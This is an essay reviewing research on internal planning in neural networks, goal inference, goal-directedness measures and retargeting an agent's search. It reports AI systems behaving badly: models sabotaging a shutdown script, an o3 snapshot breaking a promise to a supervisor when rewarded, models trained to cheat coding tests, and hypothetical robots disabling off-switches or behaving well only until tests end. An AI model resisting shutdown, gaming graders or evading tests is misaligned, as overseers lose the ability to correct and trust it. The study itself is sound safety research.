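Some chess networks play well without an external search program, which raises the question of whether they search internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 109-million-parameter network from Leela Chess Zero. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't, since the weaker network's failure suggests that rules of thumb aren't enough to solve them.

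In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes a third move. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that altered the best first move. They then patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original board, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land, in a later layer, reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough, on average, to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the one they had changed and the one where the first move landed, would have reduced it only to about 37%. If the network judged only the present position, the third move's square should not have had an unusually large effect.

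One component often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues blocked this connection by setting a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but planning also involves choosing between possible futures. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, as expected if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth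 and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint. The results depended heavily on the type of position, so the network may have several specialised methods instead of a general search.

The network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* decodes the network's preferred move after each layer and identifies 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output didn't. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. In 97.0%, the part of the network that predicts the game's result gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one played. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

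### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that when their model Claude writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it can choose the rhyme first and then write a line that leads to it, instead of improvising most of the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

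"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" breaks down the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that each tend to stand for one concept. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

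When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it to fit. They also took 25 other poems and added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In a poem about moonlight, for instance, adding "green" produced a line about a meadow. In the couplet about the rabbit, the same kind of change had an effect only when they made it at the line break. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

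Hanna and Ameisen used this work to define latent planning, which is planning that a model does without writing it down. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must cause it to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas". This counts as latent planning only if that representation helps cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

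A simple test of planning is whether a model can choose correctly between "a" and "an". The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model needs some representation of "accountant" before it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family of open models. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Turning off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and turning them up made models that had failed more likely to choose correctly. In a similar test with numbers, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

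These plans reach only a word or two ahead. On couplets, the largest model Hanna and Ameisen tested rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When they replaced the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line with features for a different sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The swap also changed the words before the last one, but not in a way that prepared for the rhyme. When they removed the last word and had the steered model fill it in again, it was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the altered line than after the original one.

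The models mostly wrote the second line with little planning, and used the sound from the first line only when they were near the end. Short phrases were an exception. For example, a feature for "night" could lead a model to write "in the" first.

Other studies of open models disagree about how common this kind of planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reported it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that steering changed both the rhyme and the words before it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested Anthropic's finding on small open models. Changing features at the line break had no effect on the intended rhyme across 8,640 lines, and the models chose the rhyme only when they wrote it.

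The papers may disagree partly because they differ on what counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen also saw steering change the middle of a line, but their test required the new words to make the new rhyme more likely. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which covers three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, sets two standards. The weaker one requires only that a probe find the information, and the stricter one requires patching to show that the model uses it. Size probably matters too, since *Planning or Improvisation?* estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models it tested. It also acknowledges that the small models could have plans in a form its methods can't detect.

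### How far ahead language models plan

A rhyme may be only ten words away, but a model's written reasoning can be thousands of words long. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the next eight tokens of a model's reasoning from its activations. For each of the next two tokens, the correct one was among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time. The probes could predict much further ahead only on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. Even this may not be planning, because repetitive text is easy to predict, as in Hanna and Ameisen's example of counting in twos. On other tasks, there was no sign of a precise overall plan early in the reasoning.

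*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also found that the signs of planning became much weaker with distance in a Llama model and a Qwen model generating random samples. As the text grew longer, the activations became much better predictors of what was coming. The models seem to have settled into a plan as they went along instead of starting with one.

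Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual way of training language models does little to encourage planning. A model learns to predict each token of an existing text. If it doesn't plan for "accountant" and so fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" correctly. In reinforcement learning, a model often has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes, which may encourage more planning. If so, results from models trained mainly to predict text could underestimate how far ahead other models plan.

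### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a map and a plan inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a text grid showing walls, a goal and its own position. At each step it reasoned in writing and then moved one square. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares.

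The model was good at reaching goals that required an intermediate step. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model associates keys with making progress in games.

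They then trained a probe to identify what was on each square of the grid. It was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, but it was vague about walls. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe scored 39.1%, compared with 75.7% for a more complex probe. The map in this model is therefore harder to read than the arrows in the Sokoban network.

Arghal and colleagues found that 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Some of the model's errors may therefore have come from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

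These figures don't establish that the model used the map. On an open grid with the goal above and to the right, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so random moves would be optimal half the time. About 87% of the model's actions were optimal on the real grid, a higher share than on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurry map to a single position each for the model and the goal. The decoded map fitted the actions better when they allowed several possible positions, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

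A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned. It got five moves in a row right at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would give 25% and 0.1%, so the activations contain some information about later moves.

The decoded moves also show some sign of belonging together. Before the reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance on each of five moves, it would get all five right only 1.2% of the time. Straight paths could account for some of the difference between that figure and the probe's actual rate, because a probe that predicts the same direction for every move on a straight path only has to get that one direction correct.

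Patching provided little evidence that the model used the information the probes found. Arghal and colleagues moved the goal or the model's position in a copy of the grid, then patched activations from a run on that copy into the original run. This changed the model's actions only when they patched all the layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. Patching a single layer at the tokens the probes read had no effect. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost like giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model might keep a plan. Arghal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the information the probes found affects the model's actions.

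### Whether written plans drive behaviour

GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it moves, so its plan might be mainly in the text. Some of the results fit this idea. After the reasoning, the model gave its chosen action a probability close to 1, its next move became easier to decode, and the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. We would expect this if the reasoning settled the move and the model no longer needed as much information about the grid. But it doesn't show that the text contained the real reasons for the move.

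A model can be wrong about how it reached an answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and then asked how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But some of its features had estimated that the sum was near 92, while others had used the final 6 and 9 to work out that it ended in 5, and the model had combined the two results. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

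The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also be misleading. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives a maths example in which Claude starts with the number it should end up with and then finds steps that lead there. One reader saw this as a special case of planning ahead, since Claude does the same when it finds a line that leads to a rhyme. The written steps look like a derivation of the answer, but Claude worked backwards from the answer to produce them, so the plan it followed differs from the one in the text.

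Researchers can test whether a written plan affects a model's actions by editing the plan, as they do with activations. If they change "go right" to "go left" before the model chooses its move, and the model goes left, the text influenced that move. The result may not apply to other tasks, because a model may depend on written steps when a problem is too long to solve in its activations but not when the problem is easy.

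This affects how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Researchers have caught models scheming (working towards secret goals) because the models wrote about it. A model that could make the same plans without writing them down might leave no such evidence. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, though the ability to plan increased with size.

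### One planner or many

In the Sokoban network, the same weights extend paths on every board, so Taufeeque and colleagues could strengthen all its plans with one change. Hanna and Ameisen found no such general mechanism in Qwen-3, where the process that prepares for "an accountant" differs from the one that handles couplets. They think models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with tasks where planning most improves their predictions. If larger models are similar, finding and monitoring one planning mechanism would provide little assurance about the others.

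Larger models may also have a general planner that nobody has found. Plans were easier to look for in the Sokoban network because its memory matches the board, so Bush and colleagues could guess what a plan would look like. It is much less clear what to look for in a language model planning a research project. Hanna and Ameisen add that few researchers have traced mechanisms in open models with more than 8 billion parameters, partly because the tools for breaking down their activations are rarely available. Until that changes, failing to find a general planner in a large model will be only weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

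## Predicting an agent from its goals and plans

An overseer who can't find a plan inside a network still has to predict what the network will do. People predict each other without looking inside anyone's head. They work out what someone wants and believes, and expect that person to act on those beliefs to get what they want. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance" and applied it to animals and machines too. A chess player can predict that a program will protect its queen without reading its code. In Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system whenever doing so helps us predict what it does, even if nothing inside it resembles a goal or a belief.

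*Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses a rat to illustrate how to predict an agent's behaviour from its goals. The rat has learned to take three steps and push a lever when a note sounds. Suppose someone then puts the rat six steps from the lever. Its past movements suggest that it will take three steps and paw the air, but if we think it is trying to get food, we will predict that it takes six steps and pushes the lever.

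### Whether a prediction will hold in new situations

jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, used Dennett's idea to explain what people mean by an agent. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed with most of this but thought it could not support arguments about dangerous AI. Those arguments predict that a system will do something it has never done before, such as cause human extinction. If "the system has a goal" only means that goal-based predictions have worked so far, why should they work in a situation unlike any that people have observed? Shah thought the reason had to come from elsewhere, such as the system's mechanism, trends across earlier systems, or the kinds of solution that training tends to find. jbkjr agreed that something more was needed, and suggested that a goal-based model will keep working only if it closely matches what actually causes the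 behaviour.

A planner is one such cause. An observer who knows the planning robot's map and goal can predict the route it will take after the caretaker locks the door, because both do the same calculation. That calculation also matched everything the habit robot did while the door was open, but only because training had given it a habit that worked with the door open.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives a similar example with two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works through the possible continuations before each move, and the other looks up its move in a table. Nobody can tell which is which by watching them play. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the one with the table loses to almost anyone.

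Even if an agent has a planner, the prediction fails if the observer assumes the wrong goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent seemed to be pursuing the coin, but when the researchers put the coin elsewhere, it often ran past it to the end. Either a planner with the goal of reaching the right-hand end or a simple habit of running right would produce this behavior.

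Knowing how a system was trained can also give better predictions than knowing its goal. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself. According to the same essay on goal-directed behaviour, anyone who knows this can guess that the program will cope badly with tactics its copies never tried, such as standing still to turn invisible. Someone who predicts only that it will do whatever wins would miss that weakness. The essay also discusses a cynical view that people describe a system as pursuing a goal mainly when they don't understand it well enough to say anything more precise.

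### Inferring a goal from a series of steps

An observer using the intentional stance must attribute a goal to an agent before predicting its behavior. In inverse planning, the observer infers this goal by using a planner to predict what the agent would do under each candidate goal, then comparing the predictions with what it did. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used this method to model how people guess where a moving figure is heading.

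Suppose a robot is either fetching a parcel from the east wing or going to its charger, and the observer starts by giving each goal a probability of 50%. The robot comes to three junctions and turns east at all of them. If it is after the parcel, it should turn east with probability 0.8 each time. If it is going to the charger, either turn is equally good, so the probability is 0.5. The three turns have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 under the first goal and 0.5³ = 0.125 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is after the parcel is

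0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125) = 0.80.

It rises from 50% to 62%, 72% and 80% as the observer watches the three turns.

The figure of 0.8 allows for mistakes. A common assumption is that an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably it picks the better one. If turning east is worth one unit more than turning west and β is 1.39, the robot turns east four times out of five. An observer who assumed the robot never made mistakes would have to rule out a goal after a single wrong turn.

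The robot might also have no goal, only a habit of turning east with probability 0.8. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the parcel and the habit each end up at 45% and the charger at 11%. More trips will eventually rule out the charger, but the parcel and the habit will always remain equally likely because they predict every turn equally well.

The two explanations predict different behavior once someone moves the parcel to the west wing and tells the robot. The robot should now turn west with probability 0.8 if it is pursuing the parcel, but 0.2 if it is following the habit. Each turn west therefore multiplies by four the odds that it is pursuing the parcel rather than following the habit, and three turns multiply them by 64. The devaluation tests on rats relied on the same kind of change.

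Inverse planning can only choose among the explanations on the observer's list. If the robot is going to an office in the east wing and that goal isn't on the list, its turns will count as evidence that its goal is the parcel. The observer also has to assume something about what the robot believes. A robot that walks up to a locked door may want to be at the door, or it may want to be on the other side and not know the door is locked.

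### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers can ask how well any goal explains what a system does, rather than which goal it has. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. They imagine agents that pursue a given goal at every possible level of skill but otherwise behave as randomly as possible. They find the agent that best predicts the system's actions, then compare its predictions with those made by treating all options as equally likely.

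In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is therefore 80% towards the cheese. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does, minus the same average for a blind guess:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The highest possible score increases with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task gives more chances to see evidence of a goal.

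MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff, a goal square and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, even though the agent still behaved perfectly. When many ways of behaving achieve a goal, success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The score stayed high when they inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour instead of specifying it, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares, as if those in particular were its goal.

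A low score can therefore mean that an agent lacks a goal, lacks skill or has an easy task. Arghal and colleagues raise the same concern about failure, which may be due to limited ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of skill with the formula

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

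In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with a random error each time. Everitt and colleagues also gave each model measuring as a separate task, to find out how well it could do it. A tower of two blocks picked at random averages 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17.4 cm, but its towers average only 16.8 cm, it scores (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

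Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. The models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting finding is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score depends on the model as well as the task. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing another goal it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short.

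Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a measure that is easier to compute. It is based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few states.

None of these scores shows whether a system has a planner. The mouse gets 0.69 for always reaching the cheese, whether it plans a route or turns towards the smell by reflex. MacDermott and colleagues also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that studying a system's internal mechanism could show which goals would persist in new surroundings, but they consider this harder to do for now.

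### What past behaviour can't settle

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment from knowing its goal and seeing everything it does in another. They assume that the agent picks whatever its world model predicts will be best, and that the model is accurate about the environment where the agent was observed.

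In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how often each one works for patients at each blood pressure level. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40% of the original patients had. For those 40%, A always worked and B worked half the time. This doesn't guarantee that the AI will now choose A, because blood pressure may only have been a sign of some hidden difference between patients, and nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to A or B once a drug has changed their blood pressure. Two world models in the paper fit everything the AI has seen but lead to opposite choices.

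| Patients | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under both models | 60% | 40% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the first model | 80% | 20% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the second model | 40% | 80% |

An observer can sometimes rule out a choice. In this simple case, the AI can't choose B under any world model that fits the data if two shares add up to more than 1: the share of all patients who had the new blood pressure and did well on A, and the share who had it and did badly on B. Here the total is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so B remains possible. If more than two thirds of the original patients had had the new blood pressure, at the same success rates, the total would have been above 1. A prediction is therefore safer when the new situation resembles ones the agent has often met.

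Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about the patients has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much past behaviour there is to study. The limits they derive on the AI's choices become looser if the AI is pursuing something that merely correlates with recovery, and disappear if nothing is known about how the two are related. Watching the AI in several environments helps the observer predict its choices. The observer also can't tell from past behaviour whether the AI considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a patient from another group would have done equally well.

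These limits apply to an agent that acts on a world model. An agent acting from a habit formed in the first hospital would keep choosing A, so an observer who doesn't know which kind of agent they are watching must also consider this possibility. Someone who could read the AI's world model would know which row of the table applied.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to stop feeling hungry. An observer has to choose how specifically to describe the goal before measuring anything. The goal may also lie partly outside the agent, as when a mouse gets cheese by looking for something yellow.

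MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Any system with fixed responses gets the maximum score if the observer assumes its goal is to give exactly those responses, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards producing its own text would be uninformative. They address this by choosing in advance which variables the goal may depend on. The score can be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable the goal actually depends on.

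Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice after the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be reasoning about the second in the same way. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and watch which patterns of behaviour emerge.

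Rajcic and Søgaard also have doubts about looking inside a system to find its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise. But their test used only raw weights, whereas the researchers who found plans in Sokoban networks studied activations and checked their findings by changing those activations.

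The argument about cheese is stronger as a warning about how we describe goals than as a case against measuring them. An observer chooses whether to ask about cheese or food, but that choice doesn't affect whether the mouse still comes when someone replaces the cheese with bread. Each such test rules out some descriptions of the goal. Some will always remain, but the differences between them matter to an overseer only if they predict different behaviour in situations the agent might face.

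### Changing what a model believes

Moving the parcel works as a test because the two explanations predict different behaviour. For a language model, an important question is whether it aims to do what its developers want or what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers in training) rewards. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so ordinary observation can't distinguish them. Asking the model directly doesn't work well either, because it may recognise the question as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

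Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the models' beliefs instead. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that mentioned none of this and calculated

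(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

An earlier version of the test failed because it described only one party's preferences. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and started using them. Giving the two parties opposite preferences removes this ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues checked the new version on models that they had trained to please a known party. A model trained to please the grader favoured the grader's preferences over the users' by 81 percentage points. The test was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

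They then applied the test to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, this time with documents about honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish the job without it.

| Snapshot | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
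|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents gave the company's leadership the opposite preference. An overseer who tested the late snapshot only while it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have found it more honest than the early snapshot.

On questions of coding style, the gaps between the grader and other parties grew during training, while the gaps between pairs such as users and leadership changed comparatively little, so the late snapshot had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The test also identified two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. One was based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

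The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, and other training set-ups could give different results. A negative result from this test would also be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, and the models didn't always recall their new beliefs during a task. More capable models might also detect the change to their beliefs.

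The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the late snapshot can't have copied its behaviour from them. It must have connected a new belief about the grader to what it should do, which a fixed response to the task could not do. This doesn't show that it had a planner, because a model could pass by following the rule "do what the grader prefers" without predicting anything further ahead.

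### Why different goals favour the same steps

The test also can't show whether pleasing the grader is the model's final aim. A model that wanted something else might please its grader to stop its developers from retraining it. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom popularized a more general version of this argument. Whatever an agent wants, it is usually more likely to get it if it stays switched on, has plenty of resources and keeps its present goal. Very different goals should therefore lead to the same intermediate steps, which researchers call "convergent instrumental goals". The standard example is a robot that has to stay switched on to fetch coffee.

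Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 points for a delivery, and there is a 10% chance that the caretaker will switch it off on the way. If it sets off at once, it earns 9 points on average. If it can disable the switch first, it loses half a point for the delay but earns 9.5. The calculation is the same for any destination in the building, so an overseer can predict that the robot will disable the switch without knowing where it is going.

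MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect its final target only through some intermediate state, it will look at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the target. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait years for evidence of a long-term goal, but may mistake the intermediate state for the agent's final target.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the weak version, a step such as avoiding shutdown would help with the agent's goal. In the strong version, that step is the best thing to do given everything the agent cares about. For example, robbing a badly guarded bank would help most people get money, but few of them do it. If the robot's engineers subtract 2 points for touching the switch, disabling it is worth 7.5 points, which is less than setting off at once, so the robot sets off. But if the chance of being switched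 off rises to 30%, setting off at once is worth only 7 points, and the robot disables the switch despite the penalty.

To get from "the agent has a goal" to "the agent will resist shutdown and seek power over the long term", the argument needs several premises:

1. The agent can predict that staying on or gaining resources would help.
2. It considers ways to do this, including some that nobody trained it to use.
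3. It chooses mainly by outcome, so no other value or rule stops it.
4. It wants the same thing in every task, and wants it beyond the end of the present one.

A planner predicts results, comes up with actions and chooses between them. The last premise concerns the agent's goal, and it can be false of an agent that has a planner. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of an assistant that makes sure someone gets to a meeting on Thursday and then, in another conversation, works on a scientific question. The assistant pursues an outcome in each task, but that doesn't mean it pursues the same outcome in all of them. The essay argues that two well-known stories depend on the agent having a fixed, long-range goal across tasks. In one, a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. In the other, it seizes control of its own reward.

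Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) describes agency as a combination of six traits that a system can have to different degrees: awareness of itself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, caring about effects that are large or far in the future, acting as a unified whole, and adapting when circumstances change. In these terms, the assistant plans and adapts but doesn't pursue one large-scale goal across tasks.

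Some researchers think that training will tend to produce such a goal anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a system which reliably does useful work must choose its actions by some consistent measure of results. Ngo suggests that a system might gradually replace its many values with simpler and more general ones, as some people do when they become utilitarians. The essay replies that the consistent measure could be "do what the user asks, within certain standards", with each request setting the particular outcome. Obedience could also be the simple value that replaces the others. Any behaviour can be described afterwards as maximising something, but this doesn't show that the system contains a fixed measure and plans by it.

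This is a good objection to the idea that a long-range goal appears by default, but it does less to rule out trouble within a single task. The delivery robot disables the switch so that it can deliver today's parcel, even though it has no preferences about tomorrow. One reader added that an agent that cares only about its current task could still prolong the task or build another system to help with it, and that system might not stop when the task ends.

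### The same behaviour without a planner

A system can learn to avoid shutdown without predicting it. Suppose the short route goes past the caretaker's desk. Most trips that way take 2 minutes, but on one trip in five the caretaker switches the habit robot off for a while and the trip takes 32 minutes. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 32 = 8 minutes, so the stored number for that route drifts towards −8. The number for the long corridor stays at −5, so the robot comes to prefer the corridor. To an observer, the robot seems to avoid the person who can switch it off.

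Language models can also acquire such behaviour from their training text, which includes many stories about machines that resist shutdown and people who gather money and power. A model could repeat a plan it has read, much as an agent with a plan library uses a recipe. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a simple task. The models may have worked out that they couldn't finish if they were off, or training that rewarded them for getting past obstacles may have given them a general habit of doing so.

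The two robots behave differently when the usual method stops working. If the caretaker moves to the long corridor, the habit robot will keep going there until it has lost enough time to change its estimate. A planning robot that hears about the move can change its route at once, or disable the switch even though it has never done so before. An overseer can therefore learn a lot about a habit from what training rewarded and from tests in similar situations, but a planner may first take a harmful step when that step becomes useful.

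A planner can also make tests less reliable. An agent acting from habit behaves differently during a test only if the test contains a cue that training has linked to a different response. A planner whose world model includes the overseer can predict what will happen if it fails the test, and behave well until the test is over.

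## Controlling an agent through its goal, model or planner

An overseer could rely less on tests by changing or restricting the parts that produce an agent's behaviour. For the mail-room robot with a map and a built-in planner, this means editing a file. For a trained network, someone has to either find the relevant part first or use a method that doesn't require finding it.

### Redirecting a search

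In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed a method he called "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that training has produced a general search process, which takes a goal as an input and can plan for many goals. It also assumes that the network has its own concept of something people would be happy for it to pursue, such as what the user intends. An overseer with good enough interpretability tools would find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the goal of the search. Wentworth expects developers would have to repeat this during training, so that the network doesn't become dangerous before anyone has redirected it.

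If this works, developers set the network's goal themselves, so it no longer matters whether training gave it the goal they meant to reward. They still have to choose a good goal, though. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a network's own concepts than "human values". He didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

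Readers objected that fast planners rely on shortcuts that suit only one goal. Suppose the delivery robot plans three minutes ahead and uses a stored estimate of the travel time from the end of each plan to the office. An overseer changes its goal to a storeroom six minutes away in the opposite direction but doesn't update the estimate. None of the robot's three-minute plans reaches the storeroom, so it chooses between them using the old estimate and sets off for the office.

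One reader made this point about Stockfish, whose rules for judging whether a move will win and tables of solved endgames would be no use to someone who wanted it to have as many pawns as possible. In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth said that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance is a useful estimate for any start and finish. A general planner could also work out new shortcuts when its goal changes. The robot, for instance, could use its map to calculate the distance to the storeroom.

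How well redirection works therefore depends on how much of the agent's skill comes from search. The reader who debated this with Wentworth expected trained networks to rely heavily on habits suited to their training and only a little on search. If a network compares only ten plans, most of its success comes from whatever suggested those ten, so changing how it chooses between them may have little effect.

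The overseer also has to change the right goal. A robot that has to unlock a door to make a delivery may run its search once for the delivery and again for getting the key. If the overseer makes "reach the storeroom" the goal of both searches, the robot will never fetch the key. Wentworth would change only the outermost goal and let the search set its own subgoals. This requires finding whatever normally sets the outermost goal and stopping it from setting another. *The pointer resolution problem* adds that a network may have only a very fuzzy concept of what people care about, in which case the overseer would have no precise goal to give the search, even with perfect access to it.

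In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They studied a network that had learned by model-free reinforcement learning to guide a mouse through mazes to some cheese. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner, and when it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the corner instead. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activations in these channels, they could sometimes send the mouse to a square of their choice without retraining the network. Their control was partial, probably because the network stored the position in several places and also steered the mouse towards the corner.

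The experiment didn't show that the network searches for a route, since people can also edit a thermostat's goal, and a thermostat doesn't search. Later experiments haven't tested the whole proposal either. Bush and colleagues redirected a Sokoban network that does plan, but they changed its plans rather than its goal. When Arghal and colleagues tried to move the goal represented inside GPT-OSS-20B, patching a single layer had no effect on the model's moves. Neither experiment comes close to giving a general planner a new goal like "do what the user intends".

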